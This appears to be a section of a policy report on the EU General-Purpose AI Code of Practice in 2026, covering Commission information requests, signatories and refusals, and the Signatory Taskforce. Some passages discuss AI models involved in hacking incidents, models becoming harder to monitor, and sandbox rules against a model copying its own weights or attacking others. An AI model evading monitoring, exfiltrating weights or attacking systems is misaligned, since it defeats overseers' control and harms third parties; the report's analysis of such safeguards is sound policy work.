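Senior Commission officials reacted on 31 July by calling on developers to have tools that monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission sent a first round of information requests to leading developers in August. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. It made the demand after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

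*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Commission's questions as a spokesperson described them to the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the problem extends beyond these incidents, because several of the chapter's safeguards depend on monitoring.

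Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An investigation on that basis would test how far the exemption for research extends.

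### Reliance on companies' own declarations

In a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

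The chapter provides some checks. Outside evaluators can send information straight to the AI Office, which can also ask a signatory for many more samples from a test. Even risk limits that signatories set for themselves would improve on earlier practice. CSET cited pre-Code assessments that found almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk.

These checks are incomplete because the signatory designs its own tests and chooses the outside evaluators. Samples can show how a model performed on a test, but not whether a harder test would have revealed more. The AI Office can evaluate models itself, but its small staff limits how often. It can also formally request information about a company's claims, as it did in October, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

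### AI agents

The chapter also fits AI agents poorly. An agent is an AI system that uses a model to carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Its capabilities depend on those tools, its permissions and the other agents it interacts with, but the chapter governs models and "not AI systems". A downstream provider may connect a model to tools that the signatory never tested. Signatories must define risk tiers by a model's capabilities, and may also include its tendency to misuse them.

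A defender of the chapter could reply that several provisions were written with agents in mind. Signatories must consider the software that others are likely to build the model into, and must test the model with the tools they plan to give it. The sources of risk they examine include autonomy, collusion with other models and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the law or other people's legal interests. A signatory that runs its own agents must monitor the model within them after release.

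Those provisions answer much of the objection for agents that the signatory builds, but less of it for agents built by others, which the signatory may be unable to observe. The summer's incidents also exposed a narrower gap in Appendix 4, which requires sandboxes to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, but not from attacking others while its weights stay in place. The signatory has to treat the danger of such attacks as a cyber or loss-of-control risk, under acceptance criteria that it writes itself. According to Uuk, the Advisory Forum, which advises on applying the AI Act, discussed agents on 16 November 2026 as a possible subject for future work.

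## Who signed, who signed in part and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed one of its three chapters. Meta publicly refused to sign any of it, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories.

### The Commission's list

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, as Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported. Dated copies of the European Commission's web page show how the list has changed since then:

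| Copy of the list | Full signatories | Changes from the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added; re-inventa appears and Re-AuditIA disappears |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta added; eight companies gone |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

All four copies mention xAI separately. The eight companies that disappeared from the list are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. They were gone by 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. They were probably still listed in early February, when the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, which matches the longer list plus xAI.

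The Commission's page does not explain the removals. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list does not show whether a company withdrew or the Commission removed it. None of the large developers left.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, a "potential future provider" may sign the Code. A company with no plans for a model with systemic risk may also sign the safety chapter voluntarily, in which case the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. A small company may therefore be on the list without having written a Framework or sent the AI Office a Model Report.

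The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and the Commission's lists confirm this. These companies have the same legal duties as any other provider on the EU market, although the open-source exemption may free them from some documentation requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office's enlarged staff would monitor Chinese as well as American companies, and gave DeepSeek as an example.

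### Why companies signed

Google signed despite serious reservations. In a blog post of 30 July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. But he remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", as Kroet reported. He warned of departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

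The Code addresses some of Google's concerns. A signatory does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and everyone who receives the signatory's documentation must keep it confidential. Google's objection on copyright is stronger, because the Code requires a complaints system for rightsholders that the 2019 copyright directive does not require.

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code was published, that it intended to sign if the Code passed its adequacy assessment. It presented this as part of its commitment to giving Europeans capable and secure AI, and argued that Europe had focused too much on regulation and too little on helping companies build. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that a year later, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.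 This description is OpenAI's own and is not independent evidence that the company complies.

In July 2025 Anthropic said that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles it had long supported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. He also welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, according to the Reuters text carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

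Companies also had a practical reason to sign, whatever they thought of the text. They would have to comply with the Act whether or not they signed, and the European Commission promised signatories greater predictability and less administrative work.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. In a post on X, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were deeply harmful to innovation. It called the copyright part overreach. The post did not identify any particular measure in either of the chapters that xAI rejected.

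xAI has made the same safety commitments as OpenAI and Google, including a Framework, Model Reports and fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. On transparency and copyright, it must use what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means" to show that its own documentation, information for downstream providers and copyright policy satisfy Article 53. It must also publish a training summary, as it would have had to if it had signed the parts on transparency and copyright.

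The Commission suggests that companies in this position compare their own measures with the Code's. Suppose xAI's crawlers obeyed robots.txt but the company had no complaints system for rightsholders. xAI would have to point out the missing system and explain why its policy satisfies the Act without one. The Commission could accept that explanation, since the Act does not mention a complaints system. A signatory to the copyright chapter would have to run the system but would have less to explain.

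Partial signing therefore gives a company some freedom over its methods, but the company must do more work to justify them. It also makes the Code less useful to others. A European business that builds on Grok cannot rely on the Code's 14-day deadline for answers when it asks xAI for information about the model, and has only the Act's general right to adequate information.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, but the Commission's September list still names xAI as the signatory. The signature form has to bind the provider, so its effect now depends on which company places Grok on the EU market, and that is unclear. If xAI still does so as a subsidiary, its signature should continue to apply, but the Commission might need a new form if SpaceX has become the provider.

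### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a LinkedIn statement that TipRanks reproduces. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures, which he did not specify, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said this would hold back both advanced AI in Europe and the European companies hoping to build on it.

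The complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. The Code uses terms such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", and a company that follows it can still lose a case under the Act. But Meta also faces uncertainty outside the Code, because it still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55, which are less specific, without knowing in advance which measures the Commission will accept.

Kaplan was on firmer ground in saying that the Code goes beyond the Act, at least as far as the wording is concerned. Several of its measures do not appear in Articles 53 or 55:

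| Subject | AI Act | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models with systemic risk | The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Independent outsiders must also test it, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Copyright | Have a policy that identifies and respects opt-outs | Also avoid recognised piracy sites and handle rightsholders' complaints |

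These measures do not necessarily exceed the Act's scope. A code that explains how to meet a broad duty has to be more specific than the duty itself, and a five-day deadline is one way of defining "undue delay". Two weeks after Kaplan's statement, the Commission concluded that the Code adequately covers the two articles, but that finding does not settle whether the Code goes beyond the Act.

The Code is also voluntary, so its extra measures do not bind Meta. Kaplan could reply that they still put pressure on Meta, because the Commission uses the Code as a benchmark for companies that refuse to sign it. That is the best argument for Meta's position, but it would be more persuasive if Meta had said which measures it objected to. Meta refused even after the Commission had clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, 2025). If Meta had objected only to the copyright measures,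 for example, it could have signed the other two chapters.

Kaplan supported the claim about harm to European companies by citing a letter in which 44 large European businesses had called on the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter is weak evidence against the Code, because the businesses wanted to delay the AI Act and published the letter on 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code came out. Some European companies would arguably benefit from the Code, since its transparency chapter entitles companies that build on a signatory's model to information about that model. Google shared Kaplan's concern about slower development in Europe but still signed the Code.

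The Commission did not respond to Kaplan's points individually. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the Code "a voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", according to AiNews, and said that companies that comply by other means might face more scrutiny from the AI Office.

### Meta in 2026

Meta has since released a new family of models called Muse. Only models that were on the market before the Act's duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, so any Muse model that Meta places on the EU market must comply from the start.

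It is unclear how Meta demonstrates compliance for these models. Kaplan did not say in his statement what Meta would do instead of following the Code. Non-signatories do not have to publish the explanation they must give the AI Office, so outsiders cannot easily judge it.

Signatories have promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta refused to sign and has made no such promise, so after a breach the Commission would have to argue about what "without undue delay" means and whether the incident was reportable at all. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) mentions Meta alongside Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose models were involved in recent hacking incidents.

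Although Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code, the European Commission lists it among the companies that signed the separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office announced in early 2026 and chairs, is a forum where signatories can discuss with the Office how to apply the Code. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to Werner (2026) in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year, and members can request additional meetings. It may comment on draft guidance and collect views from outsiders, but the Office must still hold its usual public consultations. The Office publishes a list of members and meeting summaries, leaving out confidential business information.

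At the Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' Frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Under such a clause, a company may go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one, on the reasoning that its own model would add little to the existing danger.

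These clauses could seriously weaken the commitment in the Code to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable. If several companies had such a clause, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their limits. The AI Office told the meeting that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to CADE's summary, it did not ask companies to delete them.

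The Office also explained how companies can learn about risks by studying how people use a model after its release. On copyright, it reminded signatories that they must publish information about their crawlers and how they respect opt-outs.

The Taskforce gives signatories an early view of how officials interpret the Code and a chance to influence that interpretation. Meta did not sign, so it has no such opportunity. Rightsholders and safety groups are not members either, which makes the published summaries important for checking whether companies are persuading the Office to interpret the Code leniently.

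### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" and describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to meet the standards of its three chapters.

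The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name them, but Borak reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean the Commission has opened a formal investigation.

Most of the questions concerned copyright and safety. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, explained what it wanted to know. All of the more than 30 companies had to describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain:

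- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, through both cybersecurity and physical protection;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

These subjects closely match the safety chapter's commitments on security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. A signatory that had kept those commitments should have been able to answer largely from its existing Framework and Model Reports, while a non-signatory might have had to write much of the material from scratch. Avoiding that work is probably the clearest practical advantage of signing so far.

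There is no sign that the Commission chose recipients according to whether they had signed. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them in recent months. On copyright, it wrote to developers that had not published a training summary or had not replied to informal questions. A developer could have done or failed to do either of these things whether or not it had signed.

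The Commission's list had only 22 names at the time, including xAI, so at least nine recipients of the requests had not signed any part of the Code. This does not prove that non-signatories were treated more harshly, because there are many more of them. Testing the Commission's promise of lighter supervision would require the names of the recipients and the questions each one received.

A company that ignores a request risks a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv. Signing the code does not exempt a company from this procedure or guarantee that it will cooperate quickly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Anthropic was a full signatory throughout, but the Commission could not yet compel access. In October, the Commission also sent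 questions about the summer's incidents to two full signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI.
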